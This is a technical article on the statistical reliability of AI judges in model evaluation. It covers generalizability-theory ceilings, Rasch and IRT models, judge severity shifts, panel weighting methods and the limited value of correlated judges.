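Suppose Ash deserves 4.0 out of 5 and Birch deserves 3.5. A judge who takes a point off everyone gives them 3.0 and 2.5, so Ash still leads by half a point. A judge who takes 1.0 off Ash but only 0.2 off Birch gives them 3.0 and 3.3, so Birch leads. When the same judges mark both candidates on the same items, the judge, item and item × judge terms all cancel in the comparison. If a strict judge marks only Ash's answers, the strictness counts against Ash, which is why Zhu and colleagues rotate their judges.

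### The single-judge ceiling

The terms that don't cancel make up the error in a candidate's average score. With n_i items, n_j judges and n_r runs of each judgment,

σ²(error) = σ²(model × item)/n_i + σ²(model × judge)/n_j + σ²(model × item × judge)/(n_i n_j) + σ²(noise)/(n_i n_j n_r).

The reliability of the scores is then

σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + σ²(error)).

This is roughly the correlation to expect between the candidates' scores in this evaluation and their scores in another with new items and judges of the same kind. By convention, 0.80 is good enough for many purposes.

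Once researchers have estimated the variances, they can predict the reliability of designs they haven't tried. In *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory*, Song, Lee and Jiao (2025) did this for 30 students' answers to a Chinese exam with story-writing and email tasks. With two raters and two tasks of each type, reliability was 0.81 for human raters and 0.71 for AI raters. A single human rater would need at least four tasks of each type to reach 0.80. In a model ranking, the models being ranked take the place of the students.

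With one judge, adding items shrinks every error term that contains n_i. The model × judge term doesn't contain it, so the error never falls below σ²(model × judge), and reliability never rises above

σ²(model) / (σ²(model) + σ²(model × judge)).

Even with unlimited items, reliability with a single judge cannot exceed the variance between models divided by the sum of that variance and the model × judge variance. If the variance between models is 0.06 and the model × judge variance is 0.04, this ceiling is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.04) = 0.60. Averaging over judges divides the model × judge variance by the number of judges, so two judges would raise the ceiling to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.02) = 0.75. Reliability above 0.80 would require at least three judges, whose ceiling is 0.06/(0.06 + 0.0133) = 0.82.

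The other variances matter when items are limited. If the model × item variance is 0.3, and the three-way interaction and noise add up to 0.5, a single run of each judgment gives these results:

| Judges | Items | Judgments per candidate | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 0.47 |
| 1 | 300 | 300 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 900 | 900 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 300 | 900 | 0.80 |

With a single judge, tripling the items from 300 to 900 barely improves reliability. Dividing the same 900 judgments among three judges raises it from 0.59 to 0.80.

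### Anand's measurements

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) estimated these variances for AI judges. The preprint's main experiment ran 14 models under three prompt configurations each, giving 42 candidates. Nine AI judges scored every answer three times from 0 to 5, using one general rubric. The items were random samples from MT-Bench (42 items), AlpacaEval 2 (32) and Arena-Hard (17), plus 30 items Anand chose because models had scored very differently on them in an earlier test. The 30 chosen items had 59 candidates, including duplicates that served as a check.

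Anand counts about 350,000 judgments. The four main designs would produce about 151,000 of these, so the rest presumably come from follow-up experiments. At first, 99.8% of the repeated judgments were stored copies of earlier replies, which made the judges look perfectly consistent.

Six of the judges were current models from two companies. The other three were a deliberately weak model, an older model of a kind often used in published work, and a duplicate of one of the six, accessed through a different provider. The last column for each panel shows how many judges it would take to reach 0.80 with 30 items and three runs.

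| Item set | Ceiling, nine judges | Judges needed | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 25 | 0.798 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 7 | 0.829 | 3 |
| Selected items | 0.746 | 2 | 0.929 | 1 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 2 | 0.918 | 1 |

With all nine judges, no item set's reliability ceiling reaches 0.80. With the six current judges, every set except MT-Bench reaches it. Removing only the weak judge raises MT-Bench's ceiling from 0.600 to 0.691. A reliability figure therefore applies only to a particular population of judges, and Anand treats the six current judges as the main one because few people would choose the weak judge. The duplicate judge added almost nothing, since it disagreed with its original only 1.4% to 5% as much as different current models disagreed with each other.

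Anand concludes that a single current judge can't reach 0.80 on MT-Bench, however many items there are. The estimate of 0.798 is too uncertain to support this conclusion, because its 95% interval runs from 0.68 to 0.87.

The figure of 25 judges has more to do with the 30 items than with the judges. For the nine-judge panel, Anand reports a variance of 0.044 between candidates and 0.286 for model × item. With 30 items, the model × item term alone accounts for nearly all the error that a reliability of 0.80 allows, so it takes many judges to average their own errors down to almost nothing. With MT-Bench's full 80 items, the same formula gives about five judges, and with unlimited items it gives three.

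As the number of judgments grows, the best designs add both items and judges. For MT-Bench, Anand calculates that the best design uses 30 items and four judges for 120 judgments per candidate, and 108 items and ten judges for 1,080. Having each judge evaluate each item once was best at every total, because repeats reduce only the noise term, while a new item or judge also reduces other errors.

The 42 candidates also make the models look easier to separate than they are, because each of the 14 models appears under three prompt configurations. On MT-Bench, these configurations accounted for 56% of the variance between candidates. Treating each model as one candidate lowers the nine-judge ceiling from 0.600 to 0.404. The models also ranged from 2024 releases to the newest, which makes them easier to separate. Among ten current frontier models, differences between candidates made up only 2.8%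 of the variance in MT-Bench marks, but 15.7% on Arena-Hard.

### The effect of the benchmark's own prompt and scale

All of these results use Anand's general rubric. MT-Bench has its own judging prompt, a scale from 1 to 10, and reference answers for its maths, reasoning and coding questions. To see how much the difference mattered, Anand scored MT-Bench answers both ways and compared the results for the 38 candidates, 33 items and eight judges common to both.

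| | General rubric | MT-Bench's own method |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance between candidates | 4.8% | 8.4% |
| Single-judge ceiling | 0.623 | 0.798 |
| Judges needed for 0.80 with 30 items | 18 | 3 |

The second ceiling matches the one for six current judges by coincidence. The experiment changed the prompt, scale and reference answers together, so it can't show which of them helped. Reference answers may have, since they reduced GPT-4's errors on maths questions in a small test by Zheng and colleagues.

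Near the ceiling, small changes in the estimates greatly change the number of items required. Before Anand matched the two versions, the ceiling for MT-Bench's own method was 0.804, and one judge needed 860 items to reach 0.80. After matching, the ceiling was 0.798, so no number of items could reach 0.80. A target of 0.75 gives a steadier comparison and requires 77 items with one judge or 30 with two.

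### Published gains and the smallest detectable difference

Reliability depends on how far apart the candidates happen to be. An evaluator comparing two particular models needs to know how large a gap has to be before it means something. Anand uses

minimum detectable difference = 1.96 × √(2 × σ²(error)).

The formula includes a factor of 2 because both candidates' scores contain error. In the worked example above, the minimum detectable difference is 0.55 points with one judge and unlimited items, and 0.34 points with three judges and 300 items. These are the smallest observed gaps that would count as statistically significant. If the true difference is exactly that size, an evaluation will detect it only about half the time. For an evaluation to detect it 80% of the time, the true difference must be about 1.4 times as large.

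With one judge and 30 items, the minimum detectable difference was 0.58 points out of 5 on AlpacaEval 2, 0.63 on MT-Bench, 0.71 on Arena-Hard and 1.24 on the selected items. The last figure is high partly because scores on those items were more spread out, so it doesn't mean they are the worst set. According to Anand, resampling only the items would give uncertainty intervals 1.3 to 2.8 times too narrow, because it leaves out the disagreement between judges.

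Anand then collected improvements that papers had claimed on AI-judged benchmarks. Sixty could be converted to a 0–5 scale, and their median was 0.28 points. Of these, 17 were on MT-Bench, with a median of 0.17 points. All 17 were smaller than 0.54 points, the smallest difference Anand estimates one judge could detect with MT-Bench's full 80 items.

The 17 improvements may still be real. The 0.54 threshold is based on the general rubric and all nine judges, including the weak one. It also applies to two candidates picked at random, while papers usually compare a method with a closely related baseline. A judge who likes one of them probably likes the other too, which would make the model × judge error smaller. And a paper that claims only that one named judge prefers its method doesn't have to allow for other judges, so the model × judge term can be left out. Anand's variances then imply a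 threshold of about 0.25 at 80 items, which is still above the median MT-Bench gain.

### Why pairwise judging had a higher ceiling

Anand also ran a smaller experiment with pairwise comparison. Four judges compared 12 candidates with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o-mini, on 24 items, judging each pair twice in each order. The fit that averaged both orders used 11 candidates and 19 items after incomplete data were dropped. The variance between candidates was 0.0801 and the model × judge variance was 0.0011, which gives a ceiling of 0.986 (95% interval 0.934 to 1.000). One judge was enough to pass 0.80.

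The ceiling formula also applies to pairwise judging, because extra items can't reduce the model × judge term there either. The pairwise ceiling was high because the judges largely agreed about how often each candidate beat the baseline. When judges give scores, a high ceiling also requires them to agree about how much better one answer is than another. In the CyclicJudge experiment, Claude's scores for the candidates were much more spread out than Qwen's. Even if two such judges ranked the candidates in the same order, the different gaps between their scores would count as model × judge variance. The low ceilings are therefore evidence about pointwise scoring, especially with a general rubric, and not about AI judging as a whole.

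The exact ceiling is uncertain because there were only 11 candidates. They ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 mini, and large differences between candidates raise the ceiling. Without the 2023 models, the ceiling was still 0.954 in one order and 0.974 in the other, though only nine candidates remained. The pointwise experiment used more judges and different candidates, so a fairer test would compute the pointwise ceiling for the same 11 candidates and four judges. Pairwise comparison also doesn't guarantee agreement. The two invented judges both made pairwise comparisons, but one ranked Cedar first and the other ranked it last.

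Position bias was the main problem. A candidate won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and the advantage varied between candidates, reaching 25 points for one. The median gain in the 53 win-rate comparisons that Anand collected from papers was 7.0 points. An evaluation that always shows the new model first could therefore produce a gain of that size from position alone.

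Even with both orders, 37 of the 53 published gains were too small for one judge to detect. The minimum detectable difference was 10.1 points with 500 items, the size of Arena-Hard, and 9.8 with AlpacaEval 2's 805. Most of this threshold comes from using a single judge, since the reported variances imply a threshold of 9.2 points even with unlimited items, though Anand attributes it to 7 points being a small effect over a few hundred items. Adding a second judge lowers the 500-item threshold from 10.1 to 7.5 points. A ceiling of 0.986 is compatible with such a high threshold because the candidates' win rates ranged from 10% to 87%, and one judge can easily rank candidates that far apart even if it can't separate two that differ by 7 points.

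### Reliable scores that don't match the experts

Adding judges and items can make an evaluation more reliable without making it much more valid. On SummEval's machine-written summaries, Anand compared one AI judge on 10 items with nine judges on 50. Reliability rose from 0.71 to 0.96, but Kendall's tau with the experts' scores rose only from 0.60 to 0.71. The larger design was hardly better at finding the three systems that the experts rated highest. It averaged out the judges' individual biases, but not the ways they all differed from the experts.

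The reliability of human raters is also limited. On the same summaries, rater × system variance was 0.07 to 0.13 times the variance between systems for AI judges, 0.34 times for experts and 0.67 times for crowd workers. On the Chinese exam, however, Song and colleagues found that the two trained human raters were more reliable than the AI raters. Their seven AI raters included models as old as ChatGPT-3.5, and the two tasks were very different, so we can't conclude from either result whether people or AI models are more reliable in general.

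### What one judge under one prompt can't reveal

All these estimates need several judges. In the worked example, a single judge's scores over unlimited items would have a variance of 0.10 between candidates. That could be 0.06 from the models and 0.04 from the judge's particular tastes, for a ceiling of 0.60. It could also be 0.10 from the models and nothing from the judge's tastes, for a ceiling of 1, or 0.02 from the models and 0.08 from the judge's tastes, for a ceiling of 0.20. The scores would be identical in all three cases. Running the judge again would measure its noise but wouldn't show which case is true.

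Some evaluators nevertheless borrow reliability statistics that need only one set of verdicts. Zhu (2026, not the Zhu who led the CyclicJudge study) shows how these statistics can mislead in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. One of them, KR-20, measures whether answers that satisfy one point on a checklist tend to satisfy the others.

Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 check 210 short science answers against checklists of ten points. The answers were assembled from prepared sentences, so Zhu knew the correct verdict on every point. On the 180 answers for which Haiku gave readable verdicts, it misjudged 4.7% of the points, nearly always by accepting a point that the answer hadn't made. KR-20 was 0.522 for Haiku's verdicts and 0.523 for the correct ones. A perfect judge would therefore have scored almost the same as Haiku, so a KR-20 of 0.52 on these answers isn't evidence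 of a mediocre judge.

The match is partly luck. Random errors at Haiku's rates would have lowered KR-20 to 0.47, but Haiku's errors were concentrated in certain answers, which raised it again. More broadly, KR-20 depends heavily on how much the answers differ in quality. In simulations with the error rate fixed at 4.7%, it ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on this variation. A judge with a 20% error rate could score slightly higher than one with a 10% error rate if the answers it graded varied more in quality.

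The other two statistics in the paper, the dependability index and Livingston–Lewis accuracy, treat the ten checklist points as a sample from a longer list and count variation due to the choice of points as error. Even a perfect judge therefore scores well below 1. The correct verdicts had a dependability index of 0.54 and a Livingston–Lewis accuracy of 0.78, compared with 0.60 and 0.81 for Haiku. Both statistics are easy to mistake for the chance that a pass-or-fail decision is right, but with a pass mark of five points, Haiku's decisions were right 92.8% of the time.

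Zhu also recommends calculating such a statistic on reference labels, to see what a perfect judge would score. Without labels, an evaluator can vary the wording of the judging prompt. In simulations of a judge that always repeats itself under a fixed prompt, rerunning it would suggest perfect reliability, while trying three wordings gave an average reliability estimate of 0.865. Estimates from only three wordings are imprecise, and most individual simulated studies fell between 0.67 and 0.99. Varying the prompt also shows only how much one judge depends on its instructions, so measuring the variance between judges still requires several judges.

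### Item response theory and the Rasch model

Generalizability theory estimates how much judges differ overall, while item response theory describes individual judges or prompts. Item response theory comes from testing, where it relates a student's answers to the student's ability and the difficulty of each question. For AI judges, the quality of the judged answer replaces ability, and the judge or its prompt replaces the question.

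Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, use a version called the graded response model:

P(mark of at least k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b_k))).

Here θ is the quality of the answer, a is how sharply the marks separate good answers from bad ones, and b_k is the quality at which an answer has an even chance of getting k or more. Each prompt wording has its own a and b values. Choi and colleagues gave seven AI judges four versions of each prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with synonyms. They checked how much the fitted results varied between versions, and what share of the variance in estimated quality reflected real differences rather than estimation error. They call this share marginal reliability and consider anything below 0.7 a sign that the model isn't suited to judging.

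No judge passed both checks on every criterion. All seven had a marginal reliability between 0.34 and 0.53 when rating whether chatbot replies were understandable. Zhu objects to blaming the judge for a low figure, because this statistic also depends on how varied the answers are, and the results support that objection. Since all seven judges did badly on this criterion and most did well on others, the likely cause is either the criterion, which allowed only two possible marks, or the replies, which may nearly all have been understandable. For how natural the replies sounded, reliability rose from 0.57–0.87 with three possible marks to 0.91–0.95 with five. Seven marks brought no consistent further gain.

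The many-facet Rasch model is simpler. It gives each judge one number for severity:

ln(P(k) / P(k − 1)) = θ − severity of the judge − difficulty of the criterion − threshold for mark k.

If one judge is equally likely to give an answer either of two neighbouring marks, a judge one unit more severe gives it the higher mark only 27% of the time. The formula has no parameter a, so the model assumes that all judges separate good answers from bad ones equally well. This assumption lets it put judges, answers and criteria on one scale. According to *Rating the Raters* (2026), a Rasch analysis requires the data to fit the model, so researchers who find a poor fit should question the ratings before adding parameters.

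*Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) proposes ranking candidates with this model, so that a candidate doesn't rank higher just because its judge was lenient. This correction matters only when different judges mark different candidates, because severity cancels when every judge marks every candidate. The formula also has no model × judge term that could raise the single-judge ceiling, so a judge's special liking for one candidate appears only in the residuals, the gaps between the actual marks and the predicted ones. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) examines these residuals after fitting separate Rasch models to human and AI ratings of summaries.

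### Severity in an essay-scoring audit

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) applied the Rasch model to student essays. Twelve AI judges each marked 977 practice essays for ENEM, Brazil's national secondary school exam, three times on a scale from 0 to 1,000. On average, the most lenient judge, Llama 3.3 70B, gave 30 points more than the human markers, and the harshest, Claude Sonnet 4.6, gave 189 points less. All twelve judges' marks had correlations of between 0.47 and 0.56 with the human marks, so judges with similar correlations could differ by as much as 219 points on average.

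In the audit, the variance was 14,552 for differences between essays, 4,048 for judges' severity, and about 3,716 for judges' disagreements about particular essays or writing prompts. If one judge marks all the essays and only their order counts, severity has no effect, and unlimited repeats would give a reliability of about 0.80. If the marks have to clear a fixed pass mark, severity counts as error and reliability falls to about 0.65. With a pass mark of 600, Amazon's Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all the essays, taking the human marks as correct. Adjusting for its average severity, estimated from 100 human-marked essays, cut wrongful fails to 10%, but it then wrongly passed 16% of the essays.

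A single severity number only approximated how harshly each judge marked. Sunkavalli also had the judges mark four sets of English essays. On two sets, every judge was harsher on the better essays, and on another the pattern was mostly reversed. The Rasch model also fitted the Brazilian marks poorly, partly because a judge's marks on the exam's five criteria were more alike than the model allows. Sunkavalli therefore checked the severity results against plain averages, which put the judges in the same order. Rewording the Portuguese prompt mostly preserved that order (Kendall's tau of 0.89), but rewording the English prompt changed the judges' order more (tau of 0.56).

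Updating a judge to a newer model changed its severity every time. A positive number means that the newer version gave higher marks.

| Change of judge | Average change in marks |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 |
| Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

All the judges ran on one hosting platform, so changes in its software may account for part of these shifts. The judged texts were student essays, and the shifts may differ in size for chatbot answers. But similar shifts could affect a leaderboard that keeps old scores when it updates its judge. If the new judge is harsher, models added after the update will score lower than equally good models added before it.

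An evaluator can check for a shift in scoring between two versions of a judge by having both mark the same answers. In Sunkavalli's data, 20 essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts at least 86% of the time. Detecting the 19-point shift in Claude Opus took about 100 essays.

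## Panels of judges and rankings that weight them

Updating a judge can change how harshly it marks, as the essay audit showed. An evaluator can check whether the ranking also changes by keeping the candidates' answers fixed, replacing the judge, refitting the scores and comparing the two rankings. With a panel, the evaluator can remove one judge at a time instead.

### Replacing or removing a judge

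The comparison can use Kendall's tau or the share of pairs that change order, which is often easier to picture. Without ties, that share is (1 − tau)/2. With 20 candidates there are 190 pairs, so a tau of 0.8 means 19 pairs changed order.

Leave-one-judge-out analysis recomputes the ranking once for each judge, leaving that judge out. In this invented example, three judges score four candidates on so many items that chance doesn't affect the results, and the panel score is the average of their scores.

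| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | 6.6 | 7.2 | 8.7 | 7.50 |
| Ash | 8.0 | 7.8 | 6.5 | 7.43 |
| Birch | 7.4 | 7.0 | 6.9 | 7.10 |
| Elm | 6.0 | 6.1 | 6.3 | 6.13 |

Removing Judge 1 or Judge 2 leaves the order unchanged. Removing Judge 3 changes it to Ash, Birch, Cedar, Elm. Two of the six pairs swap, so tau is 0.33, and Cedar's first place depends on Judge 3 alone.

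This test is lenient because the full and reduced panels share most of their judges. A stricter test compares the removed judge's ranking with the ranking from the remaining judges. Judge 3's ranking is Cedar, Birch, Ash, Elm, which reverses three of the six pairs and gives a tau of 0. Judge 1 has a tau of 0.33 on this test, even though removing it changed nothing.

Tau counts a swap at the bottom of the table as heavily as one at the top, so evaluators should also report whether the top-ranked model changed. They should run the old judge twice, too. If 4% of model pairs switch order between those two runs, switching to a new judge that reverses 5% has made little difference.

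### Two ways to upgrade a judge

A newer or larger judge isn't always more accurate. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) followed two upgrade paths: four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3 (1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters) and four successive releases from the Chinese company MiniMax (M2 to M2.7). They also included two judges from other developers for reference.

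The judges assessed items from four datasets: 419 adversarial pairs from LLMBar, 894 general pairs from PandaLM, 1,997 pairs with human votes from Chatbot Arena, and 200 answers to technical questions from Judge's Verdict, where each answer gets one of three marks. The figures are the share of items on which a judge matched the label.

| Dataset | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 32B | Best judge tested |
|---|---|---|---|
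| LLMBar | 46.3% | 67.8% | GLM-5.1, 90.0% |
| PandaLM | 77.9% | 76.9% | MiniMax-M2.7, 85.7% |
| Chatbot Arena | 62.5% | 68.8% | mimo-v2-pro, 74.2% |
| Judge's Verdict | 59.5% | 53.0% | GLM-5.1, 68.0% |

Yang and colleagues then ran 18 significance tests on the steps between neighbouring versions. After they corrected for the number of tests, only the step from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B was significant, and only on Chatbot Arena and LLMBar. Accuracy on LLMBar rose to 61.7%. No MiniMax step changed accuracy by more than 2.2 percentage points, and none was significant even before the correction.

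These results concern the judges' accuracy. Yang and colleagues didn't refit a ranking of candidates, and a ranking can change while accuracy stays the same. Two judges that are each right on 80% of 1,000 pairs can give different verdicts on as many as 400 of them. If those disagreements mostly favour one candidate, its rank will depend on the judge. The significance test would not detect this, because it compares the number of pairs that only the old judge got right with the number that only the new one did, and with 400 disagreements both numbers are 200.

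They also had pairs of judges debate their verdicts on LLMBar. When Qwen3 1.7B debated GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 points between the first round and the final verdict. But the software recorded any unreadable first-round reply as a vote for answer A and kept no log of these cases, so some of the gain may not come from debate.

### AlienBench

Rankings sometimes change little when a judge leaves the panel. In *AlienBench*, Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen (2026) asked each of ten models for 180 descriptions of alien creatures. Three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4) checked ten features in every description and gave a point for each one that differed in kind from those of Earth's animals. A creature that rolls earns a point for movement, but one with six legs doesn't, because it still walks.

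The stricter leave-one-out test compared each judge's ranking with the ranking from the other two. The measure was Spearman's correlation, which is the ordinary correlation between two sets of ranks. It was 0.99 for GPT-5.4, 0.94 for Gemini and 0.89 for Claude. Oppenlaender and Silvennoinen had set a threshold of 0.9 in advance, so Claude narrowly missed it. (The paper's main text says all three passed, but its appendix gives these figures.)

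They also looked for favouritism. If a judge was helping its own company's models, those models should fall in the ranking when it leaves the panel. None of the four models concerned fell. Gemini 3.8 Flash, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Luna kept their ranks, and Claude Opus 5.5 rose from fifth to fourth.

The detailed rules probably explain much of this stability, because the judges had to identify features instead of deciding which creature was more original. Rewording the request to the candidates changed the rankings more. The median correlation between rankings from different wordings was 0.75, though each model wrote only ten descriptions per new wording, so some of the disagreement between rankings is noise.

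### A parameter for each judge

Most panels count every judge's verdicts equally. The alternative is to extend the Bradley–Terry model with a parameter γ (gamma) for each judge k:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−γk(θi − θj))).

The discrimination parameter, γ, describes how sharply a judge's verdicts respond to differences in strength. If one candidate is stronger by 1, a judge with γ = 1.5 prefers it 82% of the time, and a judge with γ = 0.3 prefers it 57% of the time. Setting every γ to 1 gives the ordinary model.

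The fitting procedure weights each judge's verdicts by γ. For two nearly equal candidates, the information in a verdict is proportional to γ², so one verdict from the first judge carries as much information as 25 from the second.

Equal weighting can still produce the right order if every judge compares every pair equally often. The weak judges' votes then act like the random votes discussed earlier, which shrink the gaps between candidates without reversing them. Weighting should help most when there are few verdicts, or when the weak judges compared some candidates more often than others.

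### Dawid–Skene, Crowd-BT and BT-sigma

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate judges' error rates without an answer key. Each judge gets a table of error rates, such as how often it calls a wrong answer right. The calculation starts from the majority verdicts and repeats two steps until the numbers settle:

1. Treat the current verdicts as correct and estimate each judge's error rates.
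2. Use the error rates to recalculate how likely each verdict is to be right.

Accurate judges get more weight. If errors are independent and both verdicts are equally likely beforehand, one judge that is right 90% of the time outweighs five that are each right 60% of the time.

Crowd-BT, from 2013, applied the idea to pairwise comparisons. It assumes that a judge reports the Bradley–Terry preference with probability η (eta) and the opposite with probability 1 − η. A judge with η = 0.8 never picks the stronger candidate more than 80% of the time, however wide the gap. This model suits careless or hostile crowd workers. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* that AI judges are rarely hostile but differ in how well they notice small differences. (This is a different group from the Xu and colleagues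 who studied length correction.) A discrimination parameter, γ, fits that pattern better. Even a judge with γ = 0.3 picks the stronger candidate 95% of the time when the gap is 10.

*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) introduces BT-sigma, which replaces γ with 1/σ (sigma), so a discriminating judge has a small σ. It uses probabilities instead of plain verdicts. For example, a judge might give answer A a 70% chance of being better, based on the probabilities it assigns to the possible words of its verdict. Many commercial models don't reveal these probabilities, so the method mostly suits open-weight models, which anyone can download. BT-sigma first averages each pair's probabilities over both answer orders, then searches for the combination of strengths and σ values that best fits those averages.

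Qian and colleagues tested it with eight small open-weight judges on SummEval's machine-written summaries. The figures are average Spearman correlations with human ratings.

| Method | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Average of the judges' probabilities | 0.452 |
| Bradley–Terry on plain verdicts, equal weights | 0.473 |
| Crowd-BT | 0.484 |
| Bradley–Terry on probabilities, equal weights | 0.494 |
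| Best single judge (Gemma 2 9B) | 0.504 |
| BT-sigma | 0.505 |

BT-sigma improved on equal weighting of the same probabilities by only 0.011, and eight judges together did hardly better than Gemma 2 alone. On chatbot replies, the average gain over equal weighting was about 0.013. Still, an evaluator without human ratings wouldn't know that Gemma 2 was the best judge, and the fitted values gave some indication of which judges were good. On SummEval, 1/σ correlated at 0.72 with how well each judge matched the humans.

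### The judge-aware framework

Xu, Tan and colleagues use γ directly and add confidence intervals. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Check that a chain of comparisons connects every candidate to every other.
2. For each judge and pair, count how often the judge preferred each candidate, with a tie as half a win for both.
3. Find the strengths and γ values that make these counts most probable.
4. Calculate an interval for the gap between any two candidates.

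The third step has a single solution only under certain conditions. Doubling every strength and halving every γ leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the method requires the strengths to add up to 0 and the logarithms of the γ values to add up to 0. At least two candidates must differ in strength, because γ has no effect when strengths are equal. Every γ must also be positive, because flipping the sign of every strength and every γ would reverse the ranking but fit the verdicts equally well.

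In one test, ten AI judges compared answers from Chatbot Arena conversations. The weighted ranking of 20 models had a Spearman correlation of 0.996 with the ranking from human votes, compared with 0.970 when the judges were weighted equally. Weighting moved GPT-4 from third place to first, which Xu, Tan and colleagues describe as a correction. But GPT-4's score of 0.728 was practically level with Claude-v1's 0.725, given intervals of about ±0.21.

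The reported intervals are also slightly narrower with weighting, averaging 0.264 wide compared with 0.278, but this isn't evidence of greater precision because the two sets of scores are on different scales. The weighted scores run from −0.58 to 0.73 and the unweighted ones from −0.82 to 1.11. Relative to these ranges, the weighted intervals are about 40% wider.

In another test, six weak judges and two strong ones compared models from a set of 45. Weighting raised the Spearman correlation with a reference ranking from 0.83 to 0.92. The estimated γ values ranged from 0.05 to 3.5, wide enough for weighting to make a large difference. But the reference was the weighted method's own ranking from the complete data, which gave weighting an advantage.

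### When most of the panel shares a bias

All of these methods estimate how reliable each judge is from the verdicts alone, so a judge that disagrees with the rest can look unreliable even when it's the only one that is right.

Suppose two judges favor long answers and prefer Cedar to Ash 80% of the time, while a third checks the facts and prefers Ash 80% of the time. With equal weights, Cedar wins 60% of the comparisons, a lead of about 70 points on the Elo-like scale. If each judge instead gets a fitted weight γ, the best fit gives the third judge, the only accurate one, a γ close to zero, because negative values aren't allowed. Cedar's lead under the other two judges is about 240 points.

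Qian and colleagues reply that σ reflects a judge's internal consistency, not its agreement with the majority. This is partly true. If two judges each give Cedar a 55% chance of being better and a third gives Ash 95%, the best fit follows the third judge. On SummEval, 1/σ also had a correlation of 0.90 with how rarely a judge's preferences formed circles. But a judge that produces few circles can still be biased. Qian and colleagues accept that if most judges are consistent and share a bias, the bias may remain in the ranking, and that this can't be fixed without reference labels.

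Xu, Tan and colleagues claim only that γ measures discrimination relative to the fitted ranking, not correctness. They recommend choosing judges from several model families to reduce shared bias, but their method assumes that judges' errors are independent once the strengths and γ values are known.

### Rankings that more data can't settle

A shared bias is one reason the same scores can be compatible with opposite rankings. In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) worked out when this happens, assuming unlimited items and a judge whose error rates are the same for every candidate.

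When a judge marks answers as right or wrong, it ranks candidates in the correct order as long as it accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. Suppose it accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. A candidate that is right 60% of the time scores 66%, and one that is right 50% of the time scores 60%. Both scores are too high, but the order is correct.

With three or more possible marks, the order can be impossible to determine. In this example a judge gives the following marks:

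| Candidate | Mark of 1 | Mark of 2 | Mark of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ash | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Birch | 30% | 35% | 35% |

If every mark is correct, Birch leads by 2.05 to 2.00. But the judge may give a 2 to half of the answers that deserve a 1, in which case Ash leads, with a true average of 1.80 to Birch's 1.75. Both explanations fit the marks exactly, and marking more answers won't show which is right. Vossler and colleagues prove that adding more judges of this kind doesn't solve the problem in general.

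Even for right-or-wrong marking, the guarantee fails if a judge's error rates depend on the candidate. For example, a judge that accepts wrong answers more often when they are long will favour a candidate that writes long answers, and readers can't detect this bias from the scores alone.

### Why nine judges can be worth two

Judges that make the same mistakes add less information than their number suggests. If n judges have errors of equal variance, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ (rho), the variance of the panel's average error is

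(variance of one judge's errors) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

Independent judges would have ρ = 0. The panel is therefore worth

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent judges. As n grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

Three recent papers applied the formula to AI judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence follows from another, and used the majority view of 100 people as the reference label. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested open-weight and frontier judges on RewardBench. *SynthAVE* (2026), on product data for online shops, used 21 combinations of model and prompt.

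| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Worth in independent judges | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, seven families | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, five open-weight models with two prompts each | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 | 4.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

The formula describes the variance of an average, so it doesn't directly give the accuracy of a majority vote. To estimate that accuracy, Yang and colleagues use a model in which the share of judges who get an item right varies from item to item. Suppose nine judges are each right 70% of the time. If their errors were independent, the majority would be right 90% of the time. With a correlation of 0.39, the model gives 74%, and adding judges without limit raises it to only 75%. When they compared predictions with real votes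 on LLMBar, the median error was 7.8 points assuming independence and 0.8 points allowing for correlation. Each panel in that comparison consisted of repeated runs of one judge. The Qwen3 runs had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, so five runs were worth barely more than one.

Kohli's panel of nine judges fits the same pattern. The judges were right about 68% of the time on average, and their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. If their errors had been independent, the majority vote would have been right about 94% of the time. The judges were wrong on 9% of the items on which all nine agreed.

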